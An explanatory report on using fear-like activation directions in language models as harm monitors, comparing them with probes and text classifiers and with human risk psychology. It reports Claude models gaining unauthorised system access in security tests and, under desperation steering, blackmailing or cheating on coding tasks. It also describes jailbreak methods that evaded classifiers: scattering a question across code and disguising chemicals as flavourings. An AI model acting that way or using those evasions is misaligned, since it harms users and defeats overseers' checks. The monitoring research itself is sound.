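# Can threat-like signals inside AI models serve as harm detectors?

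## How a model's internal state is read and how a detector is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, continue a text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, the model does a long series of calculations, and whoever runs the model can record the intermediate results. Some of these results form patterns that correspond to emotions, including fear.

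In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 messages in which a user says a dose of Tylenol, a common painkiller, has taken all the pain away and asks for help getting more. When they raised the dose from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, a pattern associated with terror grew stronger inside the model before it began its reply. A monitor watching that pattern could in principle hold the reply back or alert a person. The proposal is to detect harm with such threat-like signals, meaning internal measurements that rise as a text describes greater danger. The term does not imply that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that it does.

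The alternative to reading a model's internal state is to use a text classifier, a separate model that classifies text as harmful or harmless.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then adjusts each list, partly by drawing in information from earlier tokens, so the list for the word "pain" comes to reflect whose pain it is and what dose was mentioned earlier. An activation is the list at one layer for one token, and it usually holds several thousand numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so a message of 100 tokens produces 8,000 activations.

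Anyone building a monitor therefore has to choose which layers and tokens to read. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly used one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In the painkiller test, they read the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply begins. Readings there matched the emotional tone of the coming reply more closely than readings at the end of the user's message did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59, though over only eight prompts). A high reading at the colon therefore seems to reflect the coming reply more than the user's mood. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of Llama's 80. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the activations of every layer end to end and got worse results whenever they used fewer layers.

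### From two averages to a direction

In a hypothetical model, the activations hold only two numbers. Two stories about frightened characters give the activations (5, 2) and (7, 4), which average (6, 3). Two stories about other emotions give (1, 5) and (3, 7), which average (2, 6). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the fear direction, (4, −3). Moving along it raises the first number and lowers the second, which is how the fear stories differ on average from the others. The direction's length is 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a vector of length one, (0.8, −0.6).

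The projection of a new activation onto this direction measures how far the activation lies along it. It is calculated by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the products. If the message with the safe dose gives the activation (5, 5), its projection is 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 1. If the message with the dangerous dose gives (8, 4), its projection is 0.8 × 8 − 0.6 × 4 = 4, so the fear-like signal has risen by 3.

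The real procedure is similar. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each. For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged the results over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions to get an emotion vector. Features unrelated to emotion also affected the readings, so the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions in which these varied most, and removed those directions from the vectors. No step used labels marking which texts were harmful.

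### Emotion vectors and harm probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations instead of text. The simplest sort, a linear probe, takes a projection, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is the direction, b is the constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If w is the toy fear direction and b is −2.5, the safe dose scores σ(−1.5), about 0.18, and the dangerous dose scores σ(1.5), about 0.82.

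An emotion vector and a harm probe differ in where w comes from. To make a harm probe, researchers collect texts labelled harmful or harmless, and a computer adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this for requests to help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. McKenzie and colleagues did it for "high-stakes" conversations, where a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, which is a broader target than malicious requests. Confusingly, Sofroniew and colleagues call their emotion vectors "emotion probes" when using them to read activations. A successful harm probe shows only that activations contain something that training with labels can pick out, not that the fear direction would pick it out too.

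Training can also produce a different direction from the difference of averages, even on the same examples. Suppose that, across many more stories, the second number in the toy activations varies widely for reasons unrelated to fear. A good detector should then give it little weight. The Fisher discriminant, a standard method, adjusts for this spread. If the two numbers vary independently within each group of stories, it divides each number's difference by its variance. With variances of 1 and 9, the difference (4, −3) becomes (4, −0.33), so the probe gives the second number little weight.

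A message has many tokens, so a monitor must also combine many scores into one. The simplest linear probe in the comparison by Kramár and colleagues averages over all tokens, which lets a long harmless document dilute the score of a short harmful passage. Taking the highest score avoids the dilution but lets a single stray token raise an alarm. The probe used by Cunningham and colleagues scores the conversation token by token while the model writes its reply, and keeps a running average to smooth out stray tokens.

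### Reading and steering

A direction can also be used for steering, which means adding it to the model's activations, or subtracting it, and observing how behaviour changes. Adding twice the toy fear direction to (5, 5) gives (6.6, 3.8), which raises the projection from 1 to 3 although the text is the same. Sofroniew and colleagues steered with 35 emotion vectors while Claude chose between pairs of activities. Adding the "hostile" vector on the tokens describing an activity lowered that activity's preference rating by 303 points on average, and adding "blissful" raised it by 212. These patterns therefore influence what the model does.

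A direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal state is not necessarily a good detector. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a continuous family of directions running from a discriminant like the one described above to the plain difference of averages, and tested each one for both detection and steering on three models. For truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that changed behaviour most in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied attention heads, the components through which a layer draws on earlier tokens. They found directions that detect a concept very well but push the model's behaviour the opposite way when added. Neither paper tested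 fear, but their findings make it unsafe to treat steering results as evidence about a harm detector, which only has to read the model's internal state.

### Classifiers that read the text

Developers build text classifiers either by prompting a general-purpose model to classify text, as Kramár and colleagues did with Gemini, or by training a model further on labelled examples. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models of the second kind, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which was trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses.

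Classifiers also differ in what they read. A request classifier reads only the user's request, an output classifier reads the response, and an exchange classifier reads the response together with the request that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this type, which paired a request classifier with an output classifier. The system cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to under 5%.

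Cunningham and colleagues then found ways to get past separate request and response classifiers. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question across a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it, so no part of the request looked harmful. The attacker could also have the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so the response looked innocent to a classifier that did not have the request. An exchange classifier checks the request and response together. In tests by hired attackers, the paired system let through 13 serious attacks in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier let through 2 in 226,000, roughly half the rate. Two is a small count, and the exchange classifier also used a larger model to check responses, so the added context may not account for all of the improvement.

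*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that a fixed model computes its activations from the text it receives, so an ideal classifier reading the same text could do at least as well as any probe. But real classifiers have limited size and training, and each one costs money to run, whereas the monitored model produces its activations anyway. The case for reading activations therefore has to rest on the possibility that the model has already done the difficult part of interpreting the text, and that its activations hold the result in a form a very cheap detector can use.

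### Thresholds, errors and AUROC

Probes, emotion vectors and many text classifiers produce scores, and a score that passes a threshold raises an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases that raise none. In an example with nine requests, the four harmful ones score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

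| Alarm if score is above | Harmful requests caught | Miss rate | Harmless requests flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 25% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 0% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also disturbs more innocent users. No threshold is right in every case. Google's *Classification*, a page from its machine-learning course, advises choosing one based on how serious each kind of error is.

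AUROC summarises the detector without choosing a row. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. The four harmful and five harmless requests form 20 pairs. The harmful requests score above 5, 5, 4 and 2 harmless ones, a total of 16, so the AUROC is 16/20, or 0.80. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

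AUROC is calculated without a threshold, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform differently at the false positive rate an operator will accept. A second detector might give one harmless request the highest score, rank the four harmful ones next, and put the remaining four harmless ones last. It would also rank 16 of the 20 pairs correctly, so its AUROC would match the first detector's. If no false alarms are allowed, the first detector catches half the harmful requests and the second catches none. At a false positive rate of 20%, the second catches all of them, while the first still misses one. A fear-like signal could plausibly behave like the second detector if a terrified but innocent user produced the highest reading.

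Something similar happens with real probes. The best probe from McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but in their main comparison it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate.

The number of false positives an operator can tolerate depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks the reply, that number is very small. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot use. Harmful requests are also rare, so even a low false positive rate can leave most alarms false. The first detector can have a higher false positive rate if its alarms only send cases to a slower, more accurate detector, an arrangement called a cascade. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the first-stage probe in Anthropic's cascade passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

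### Harmful requests and harmful actions

So far the monitor has been used to detect harmful requests from users. Models now also work as agents that run programs, send messages and change files through tool calls, which are instructions to outside software. An agent can do damage that no user asked for, and a monitor may be used to detect that too.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitors of both kinds. Classifiers check the inputs and outputs of Anthropic's released models and block prohibited requests, such as those for malware. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, the company added a classifier that looks for attempts by a model to break out of its test environment. When this classifier raises an alarm, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

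The second job changes what counts as a correct alarm. A request already exists when the monitor judges it, but a harmful action may not have happened yet. Gao therefore asks evaluators to state whether a monitor's target is a property of the input or a future behaviour, and when the monitor takes its reading relative to the action. In one of Gao's experiments, an agent receives a tool result containing instructions that an attacker has planted. The monitor reads the activations at the agent's next step and predicts whether the agent will follow the instructions. The presence of the planted text does not determine the outcome, because the same agent may obey on one attempt and ignore the text on another.

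For a fear-like signal, the difference could be large. A message about an overdose describes a danger, so the signal would be expected to rise. It might not rise when an agent is about to delete a company's records, because the exchange leading up to the deletion may be calm and businesslike.

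## The fear-like signal that rises with described danger

Most of the evidence that a fear-like signal rises with danger comes from Sofroniew and colleagues' April 2026 study of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other researchers have since rebuilt emotion vectors in open-weight models, but they have mostly compared how the vectors are arranged from model to model, which is easier to check than whether a reading rises with the danger described.

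### From 205,200 stories to a fear vector

Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of the 171 emotion words, or 205,200 stories in all. Every emotion had the same topics, so the topics' effect on the activations should largely cancel when the researchers subtract the average over all emotions.

Very few of the topics involve physical danger. In some, a traveller's flight is late, a neighbour wants to put up a fence, or an athlete has to switch positions. The fear vector therefore comes mostly from stories in which fairly ordinary events frighten people. None of the topics involves an overdose, so if the vector responds to one, it represents something more general than the settings of the stories.

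Claude also had to avoid the emotion word and its direct synonyms, and convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, tone of voice, thoughts and surroundings. In one "nervous" story, a student waits outside a coach's office with sweaty palms and a hammering heart. This rule keeps the vector from mostly detecting the word "afraid", but it also fills the stories with bodily symptoms.

The researchers then computed an emotion vector v at each layer in the way described earlier, by averaging the activations over one emotion's stories and subtracting the mean across emotions. To clean the vectors, they used emotionally flat dialogues that Claude had written between a person and an AI assistant. They found the principal components of the activations on these dialogues, meaning the directions of greatest variation, and kept as many, p₁ to p_K, as it took to account for half the variance.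 From each emotion vector they subtracted its projection onto these components:

v′ = v − Σ (v · p_k) p_k

In the toy example, the fear direction is (4, −3). If the neutral dialogues vary mainly in the second number, the only component is p = (0, 1). The fear direction's projection onto p is −3, and removing it leaves (4, 0), so changes in the second number no longer affect the reading. On the real vectors, this step smoothed out some of the token-to-token fluctuation, and the main findings held without it.

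Sofroniew and colleagues checked the vectors in several ways. They ran the model over a large collection of other documents and found that each vector's readings were highest on passages that illustrated its emotion. They calculated which words each vector makes the model more likely to produce, and for "afraid" these include "panic" and "terror". They also wrote twelve messages, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In the message for "afraid", someone is breaking into the user's apartment and their phone is almost dead. The vectors generally responded most strongly to the messages meant to evoke their emotions.

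### Changing only the dose

A message about a break-in is full of alarming words, so a high reading on it could come from the vocabulary alone. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote templates in which only a number changes. In one, a user says they just took a dose of Tylenol for back pain, and the number of milligrams ranges from safe to life-threatening. In a summary of the work, they report that the "afraid" reading just before the reply rises with the dose while the "calm" reading falls.

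The researchers tracked the "terrified" vector layer by layer on the message described earlier, in which the user has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for more. At the digit where the two versions differ, a 1 or an 8, the early layers show no clear gap. The gap widens in later layers, which fits the idea that the model has by then combined the number with the drug's name and the remark that all the pain has gone. It opens while the model is still processing the user's message and peaks at the colon just before the reply.

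The user in this message is cheerful, so a signal that tracked the writer's mood would stay low at both doses. A search for alarming words would find nothing in either version. The higher reading must depend on something the model learned in training about how much of the drug is dangerous. This is the most encouraging emotion-vector result for harm detection, because the signal rises with a danger that nobody in the text mentions.

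The result is also narrow. The researchers wrote only a few such templates, each designed so that a person would find one end of the scale more upsetting. A useful control would be a message in which an equally large number is harmless, such as a product code on the packet. The reading stays flat in the early layers, which suggests that the digit alone does not raise it, but later layers could still be responding to large quantities in general.

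### Layers, people and speakers

Sofroniew and colleagues found the same difference between early and late layers in other tests, which compared users who say they feel a certain emotion with users who say they do not. In early layers, both statements raised the reading on that emotion's vector at the emotion word. By the late layers, the reading for the negated statement had dropped almost to zero. A monitor that reads an early layer could therefore flag someone who writes that they are not scared.

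Another pair of messages describes a marriage going either well or badly, followed by the same sentence about an anniversary party. While the model processed that shared sentence, the "happy" vector clearly distinguished the two versions only in the later layers. If fear works the same way, a danger monitor should read late layers, because the detail that makes a request dangerous may appear several sentences earlier.

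Even in late layers, a reading mostly reflects the emotion relevant to the current phrase or the words about to come. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's mood does not match the reply expected from Claude. One user has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing. Another plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours awake. Readings at the end of the user's message and at the colon before the reply were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11.

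The readings also change depending on which person the text refers to. In 16 short passages, two people feel different emotions, and a later sentence refers back to both. When the model reached the word "her", for example, the reading for that woman's emotion rose again in the later layers, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low.

The vectors' readings on a user's own words usually match the emotion that the model infers for the user. The overdose message is an exception, because the "terrified" vector rises even though the user is in a good mood. A monitor therefore can't tell from a high reading alone whether the user is frightened or is unaware of being in danger.

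Conversations are harder to analyze because each party has their own emotions. To separate them, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. They then extracted vectors for each party's emotion during each party's turns, which gave four sets. They compared the sets using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

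The vectors for the speaker's emotion were very similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking. The vectors for the other party's emotion also resembled each other, but they were nearly at right angles to the speaker's. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers replaced the two roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2", so it does not depend on anything special about the assistant.

The fear vector from the stories is closer to the speaker's set of vectors than to the other person's, so while Claude writes its reply, it mostly measures the fear relevant to Claude's own words. The user's fear lies along a different direction at that point, and a monitor meant to detect it has to read that direction too. Sofroniew and colleagues add that this second direction also seems to contain some of the speaker's likely reaction to the other person's emotion, so it doesn't measure the user's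 fear alone.

### The search for a lasting state

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction in Claude that would show a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the emotion mattered at that moment, much as someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. They generated five kinds of dialogue, in which the speaker showed the emotion openly, hid it, talked about a neutral topic, wrote a story, or discussed other people.

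They then trained a probe on these dialogues, using labels for 15 emotions. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues was 39% to 83%, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for random guessing.

The probe failed on ordinary documents. Its readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. They think that if Claude does keep a lasting record of a character's emotion, the record either takes a form that no single direction captures or is spread over the earlier text, from which the model can retrieve it when needed.

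If a user mentions an overdose and then asks for a soup recipe, the fear reading may be back to normal by the time Claude lists the ingredients, even though the danger has not passed. A monitor that checks only occasionally could miss the danger. To be safe, the monitor would have to read every token and keep its own record of high readings. The failed search is also a warning for builders of harm probes, because this probe did well on held-out examples of the kind it was trained on.

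### What carries over to other models

The replications have mostly tested how the vectors are arranged. In Claude, the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most follows valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It accounts for 26% of the variation. The second direction roughly follows arousal, or how intense the emotion is. Researchers can compare each emotion's position along these directions with people's ratings of the same words.

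Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the original procedure as closely as its description allowed, using the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote 205,200 stories. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and only nine stories for each emotion. They generated one collection with each model and tested both collections on both models.

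| Model | Source | Stories per emotion | Correlation with human valence ratings | Correlation with human arousal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sofroniew and colleagues | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Hollowell | 1,200 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | van der Ben and colleagues | 9 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | van der Ben and colleagues | 9 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The figures for the two smaller models are the best across all layers, using stories written by Gemma. Valence replicates well. Arousal replicates less reliably, and with stories by Apertus its correlation never rose above 0.21 in either model. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated either, because it appeared as a separate axis only in late layers and only when all 171 emotions were included. The arousal result is more worrying for a threat-like signal, because intensity separates terror from mild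 gloom and seems to depend heavily on which model wrote the stories.

Much of the matching arrangement comes from which words the stories contain. Hollowell repeated the analysis on Gemma's input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer processes them. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.960 there, compared with 0.987 at layer 31, and the correlation with valence was already 0.48. The correlation with arousal was only 0.18 in the embeddings, so the rest of it must have developed in the layers. The dose test is harder than any of these comparisons because the words stay the same, but Hollowell did not repeat it.

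Hollowell tried twelve scenarios of the kind that Sofroniew and colleagues had used, such as the break-in. The right emotion did not have the highest reading in any of them. This was probably partly because the readings came from the last token of the user's message instead of the colon before the reply, and partly because each vector had its own baseline, so some read high on everything. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average over the scenarios, the right emotion was among the top 15 of 171 in all twelve. Hollowell adopted this correction only after the strict test had failed and treats the result as a clue. Because the baselines differ, an operator should not compare raw fear and anger readings to decide which emotion is stronger.

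The choice of layer also does not transfer simply between models. In Apertus-8B, the leading direction barely correlates with valence until about layer 18 of 32, after which the correlation climbs past 0.6 within a few layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation is strongest by layer 16 of 42, and with stories written by Apertus it falls almost to zero by layer 18. The original rule of reading two-thirds of the way up would land well past the peak in Gemma. Van der Ben and colleagues think the information remains, because the vectors keep much the same arrangement relative to one another, but it seems to lie along different directions in different layers.

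Nine stories may also be too few to determine a direction reliably. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, extracted vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as hardiness and helplessness, from three families of open-weight models. Vectors built from eight stories on each side separated new stories well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93, but two vectors built from different sets of eight had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the similarity rose above 0.9. Two laboratories could therefore build fear vectors that each pass their own tests but give different readings on an unfamiliar text.

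Earlier experiments had shown that role-play and first-person writing can also shift the extracted direction, so Jeong (2026) used only third-person descriptions of 21 emotions to compare twelve small models in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*. Hollowell cites Jeong for the finding that differences in implementation can reduce the agreement between two studies to a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.03.

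### A detector of racing hearts

Hollowell also ran the Gemma vectors over 47,274 documents, about 25 million tokens of web text, books and chatbot conversations, and found where each one peaked. The 20 highest passages for each of the 16 fear vectors make 320 peaks in total, but these fell on only 72 distinct spots. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages, as did "on edge" and "unnerved". Hollowell concludes that, at their highest values, the fear vectors behave like a single "racing-heart detector", with peaks that often fall on words for bodily sensations.

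The instructions for the stories are a likely explanation. Claude could not name the emotion and had to convey it partly through the body, so pounding hearts and shaking hands recur in stories for emotions from "afraid" to "unnerved". The average over many such stories would contain a good deal of this physical description. Hollowell did not test this explanation, but the consequences for a monitor are the same whatever the cause. Running sixteen fear vectors would add little to running one. And because they describe racing hearts, a thriller or a runner's account of a hard race might produce a higher reading than dry instructions for making a poison.

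The exact token on which an emotion vector peaks is often meaningless. Of the 171 vectors, 90 (53%) peaked on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word such as "the". Many of the numbers were digits in placeholders such as "NAME_1", which had replaced people's names in a collection of chatbot conversations. The emotion vectors still peaked on meaningful words more often than random directions, which had 66% of their peaks on tokens of this kind. The passages around the emotion vectors' peaks also usually fit the emotion, which is a reason for a monitor to average over a passage instead of relying on its highest token.

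Hollowell then compared each vector's readings on the stories used to extract it with its readings on ordinary text. The median gap was 2.08 standard deviations of the readings on ordinary text, and the smallest was 1.01. If both sets of readings had bell-shaped distributions of equal width, these gaps would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.93 and 0.76. The comparison makes the vectors look better than they are, since it reuses the stories from which they were extracted. The vectors with the smallest gaps were those for general distress, such as "troubled" and "upset". Hollowell suspects that distress is common in ordinary writing, which would be a problem for any monitor that has to pick out the rare dangerous case.

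### How much of the signal is fear

A vector labelled "afraid" may also respond to many things other than fear. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for eight emotions, including fear, from two small Qwen2.5 models, using short texts labelled for emotion instead of generated stories. Given only the eight readings for a tweet, a simple classifier could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 89% accuracy in one model and 91% in the other. Together, the emotion vectors therefore carry a lot of plain sentiment, and a complaint about a hotel might raise several of the negative ones.

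*The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that the fear direction has a cosine similarity of 0.68 with a direction for negative emotion in general and 0.59 with one for bad states of the world. The overlap between fear and pain depends on how the directions are built. When both start from the same neutral baseline, one of the pain directions has a similarity of 0.58 with fear. When the pain direction is instead built by subtracting a set of sentences that includes frightened ones, the similarity is 0.12.

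What the vector measures therefore depends partly on what the researcher subtracts. Subtracting neutral text from fear leaves a lot of general unpleasantness in the vector. Subtracting the average of 171 emotions, as in the Claude study, should leave less, though fear is still at the unpleasant extreme of the first axis. Scherbakov and colleagues treat the pair of opposites as the unit, because a single concept gives different directions against different opposites. Fear against calm and fear against anger would therefore be two different detectors. None of these studies measured which version finds danger best.

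An emotion vector reflects the material it was extracted from. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares vectors from stories with vectors from photographs in models that process both. The anger vector from stories made angry words more likely. In a middle layer of Qwen3-VL, the anger vector from photographs instead made words for a suit and for family members more likely, presumably because of who was in the pictures.

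Peiris (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. The model may organise its activations around features of a situation, such as how few options are left or whether the consequences can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector extracted from emotional stories would pick up those features even if it did not represent emotion. The extraction procedure cannot distinguish these possibilities because it finds whatever correlates with the emotion word. The 171 vectors would also miss any feature at right angles to all of them.

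The overdose message fits the situational account fairly well, since the situation is grave but nobody in it is afraid. That is partly good news for a harm detector, because the operator cares about the situation. But Peiris expects that, if this account is right, monitoring by emotion vectors will systematically miss dangers that people seldom describe in emotional terms. The existing experiments do not settle the question, so Peiris proposes reading emotion vectors on episodes in which a model conceals what it is doing.

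### The proposal to monitor extreme readings

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that emotion vectors could serve as live monitors. If a model's reading for desperation, anger or panic became extreme, the operator could examine its output more closely, refer the case to a person or steer the model towards calm. The researchers argue that such a monitor might work better than a list of specific bad behaviours, because a "desperate" reaction can arise in many situations.

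This proposal is mainly about the model's own conduct. It draws on experiments in which steering towards desperation made Claude more likely to blackmail someone or cheat on a programming task. The dose results are the closest evidence on whether the signal can recognise harmful requests from users, but they leave much untested. The person who has taken 8,000 milligrams needs urgent medical help and intends no harm to anyone. The researchers did not label requests as harmful or harmless, choose a threshold or measure a false positive rate.

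A signal can rise reliably with danger within a template and still make a poor detector across templates. In an invented example, the overdose message scores 1 at the safe dose and 4 at the dangerous one, while a message about driving without sleep scores 5 after a short night and 8 after two nights awake. The dangerous version scores higher in each pair, but the AUROC across all four messages is only 0.75 because the dangerous overdose message scores below the safe driving message. A threshold low enough to catch both dangerous messages also flags one of the two safe ones. An operator would face the same problem with real traffic, where every message has its own wording and subject.

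Fear-like vectors also rise in Claude's transcripts when no one is in danger. Sofroniew and colleagues searched transcripts of training tasks for the strongest responses. The "panicked" vector rose when Claude looked up a username and found no such user. The "hysterical" vector rose when Claude repeatedly counted the words in an image and announced one final answer after another. Because these examples come from among the strongest responses, they show what can set off a fear-like vector but not how often it happens.

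## How well human feelings detect danger

Claude wrote the stories used to build the fear vector, and it had learned from human writing what frightens people. The resulting signal might therefore track danger as closely as people's fear does, and it could also repeat their errors, such as fearing harmless things or staying calm about deadly ones. Psychologists have compared feelings with danger for decades, but attempts to replicate several of their best-known findings have had mixed results.

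### Judging risk by liking

Psychologists use "affect" to mean the sense that something is good or bad, whether or not the person notices it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people consult this sense when judging how risky something is. The researchers called this a heuristic, or mental shortcut, because noticing a dislike of pesticides, for example, is much quicker than recalling the evidence about them.

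The proposal explains why surveys find that people tend to see riskier things as less beneficial. Respondents tend to rate smoking and food additives as risky and of little benefit, and vaccines and X-rays as beneficial and fairly safe. If actual risk and benefit are related at all, they should rise together, because societies tolerate dangerous things that are useful, such as cars, and ban dangerous things that are useless. The ratings would show the opposite pattern if both came from a single feeling, since disliking something would raise its perceived risk and lower its perceived benefit.

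But people might also reach the same ratings by calculation, if they work out the balance of risk and benefit and report it whichever question they are asked. To separate the two explanations, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants. An on-screen clock gave 28 of the students 5.2 seconds for each item, while the other 26 had no time limit. Time pressure leaves less room for calculation, so if feelings drive the ratings, the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit should be stronger in the timed group.

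The negative correlation between risk and benefit ratings was stronger under time pressure, but how much stronger depends on the analysis. The researchers first calculated the correlation across students for each item. It averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it; for alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. When they calculated the correlation across items for each student, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The time pressure was also mild, since the hurried students spent about 4.4 seconds on each item and the others about 5.5. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007), a reprint of the 2002 chapter that gathered the evidence for the idea, describes the effect of time pressure as large, which is fair for the first analysis but overstates the result of the second.

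### Changing the feeling

In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues tried to change the feeling directly. They had 219 American students rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rate them again. Depending on their group, students read that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high, or that the benefits were low. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. Students who read about the good safety record of nuclear power lowered their average rating of its risks from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had learned nothing new about its benefits.

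In ten of the twelve combinations of text and technology, the average rating that the text had not addressed moved as the researchers predicted. This tendency in groups is a poor guide to what one person will think. Among individual students, a text shifted the rating it was meant to shift in only half of the 657 cases. Within that half, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, didn't change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

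In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this second experiment with the original texts and 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four kinds of text had the predicted effect.

| Text about the technology | Rating the text did not address | Predicted change | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
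| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

The exception is probably not an accident, because both combinations that failed in the original experiment also involved low benefit. Efendic and colleagues suggest that learning a technology is useless may not arouse much feeling. People may also know that useless things are seldom allowed to be dangerous, in which case they are drawing on knowledge of the world as well as feeling.

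The replication confirms a link between two judgements, but neither team showed that a feeling produces it, as Efendic and colleagues point out. A reader might instead reason that an industry with a good safety record is probably well run and useful. Or "risky" may be so close in meaning to "bad" that people treat the two questions as one.

Expertise only partly protects people from letting their feelings distort their judgment of danger. Slovic and colleagues describe a survey in which members of the British Toxicological Society quickly rated 30 items, including benzene, aspirin and dioxin in food, as good or bad. The toxicologists then judged the risk of a tiny exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Every risk should have been close to zero, yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists rated the risk higher for chemicals they disliked, with a median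 correlation of −0.50 between liking and risk. Their feelings about a chemical evidently influenced their judgment even though they had been told how small the dose was.

Claude's "terrified" reading changed with the dose in the painkiller messages, so it does not depend only on the drug's name. But those messages involved only one familiar drug. A test closer to the toxicologists' task would compare the readings for dioxin and aspirin at equally harmless doses.

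### Vivid pictures and large numbers

Feelings also respond weakly to quantity. In an experiment by Slovic, people rated their support for a new airport-safety measure on a scale from 0 to 20. Those who read that it would save 150 lives gave it 10.4 on average. Those who read that it would save 98% of 150 lives, which is three fewer, gave it 13.6. Slovic and colleagues explain that people can tell at once that 98% is nearly as good as possible, but have nothing to compare 150 lives with. They add that going from no deaths to one feels like an enormous change, while people hardly notice the difference between 570 deaths and 670.

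*Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) distinguishes between valuing something by calculation and valuing it by feeling. People who calculate respond steadily as the amount grows, while people who go by feeling respond mainly to whether the thing is there at all. Participants offered clearly more money to save four endangered pandas than to save one when the pandas were shown as dots, but the number made almost no difference when they were shown in photographs.

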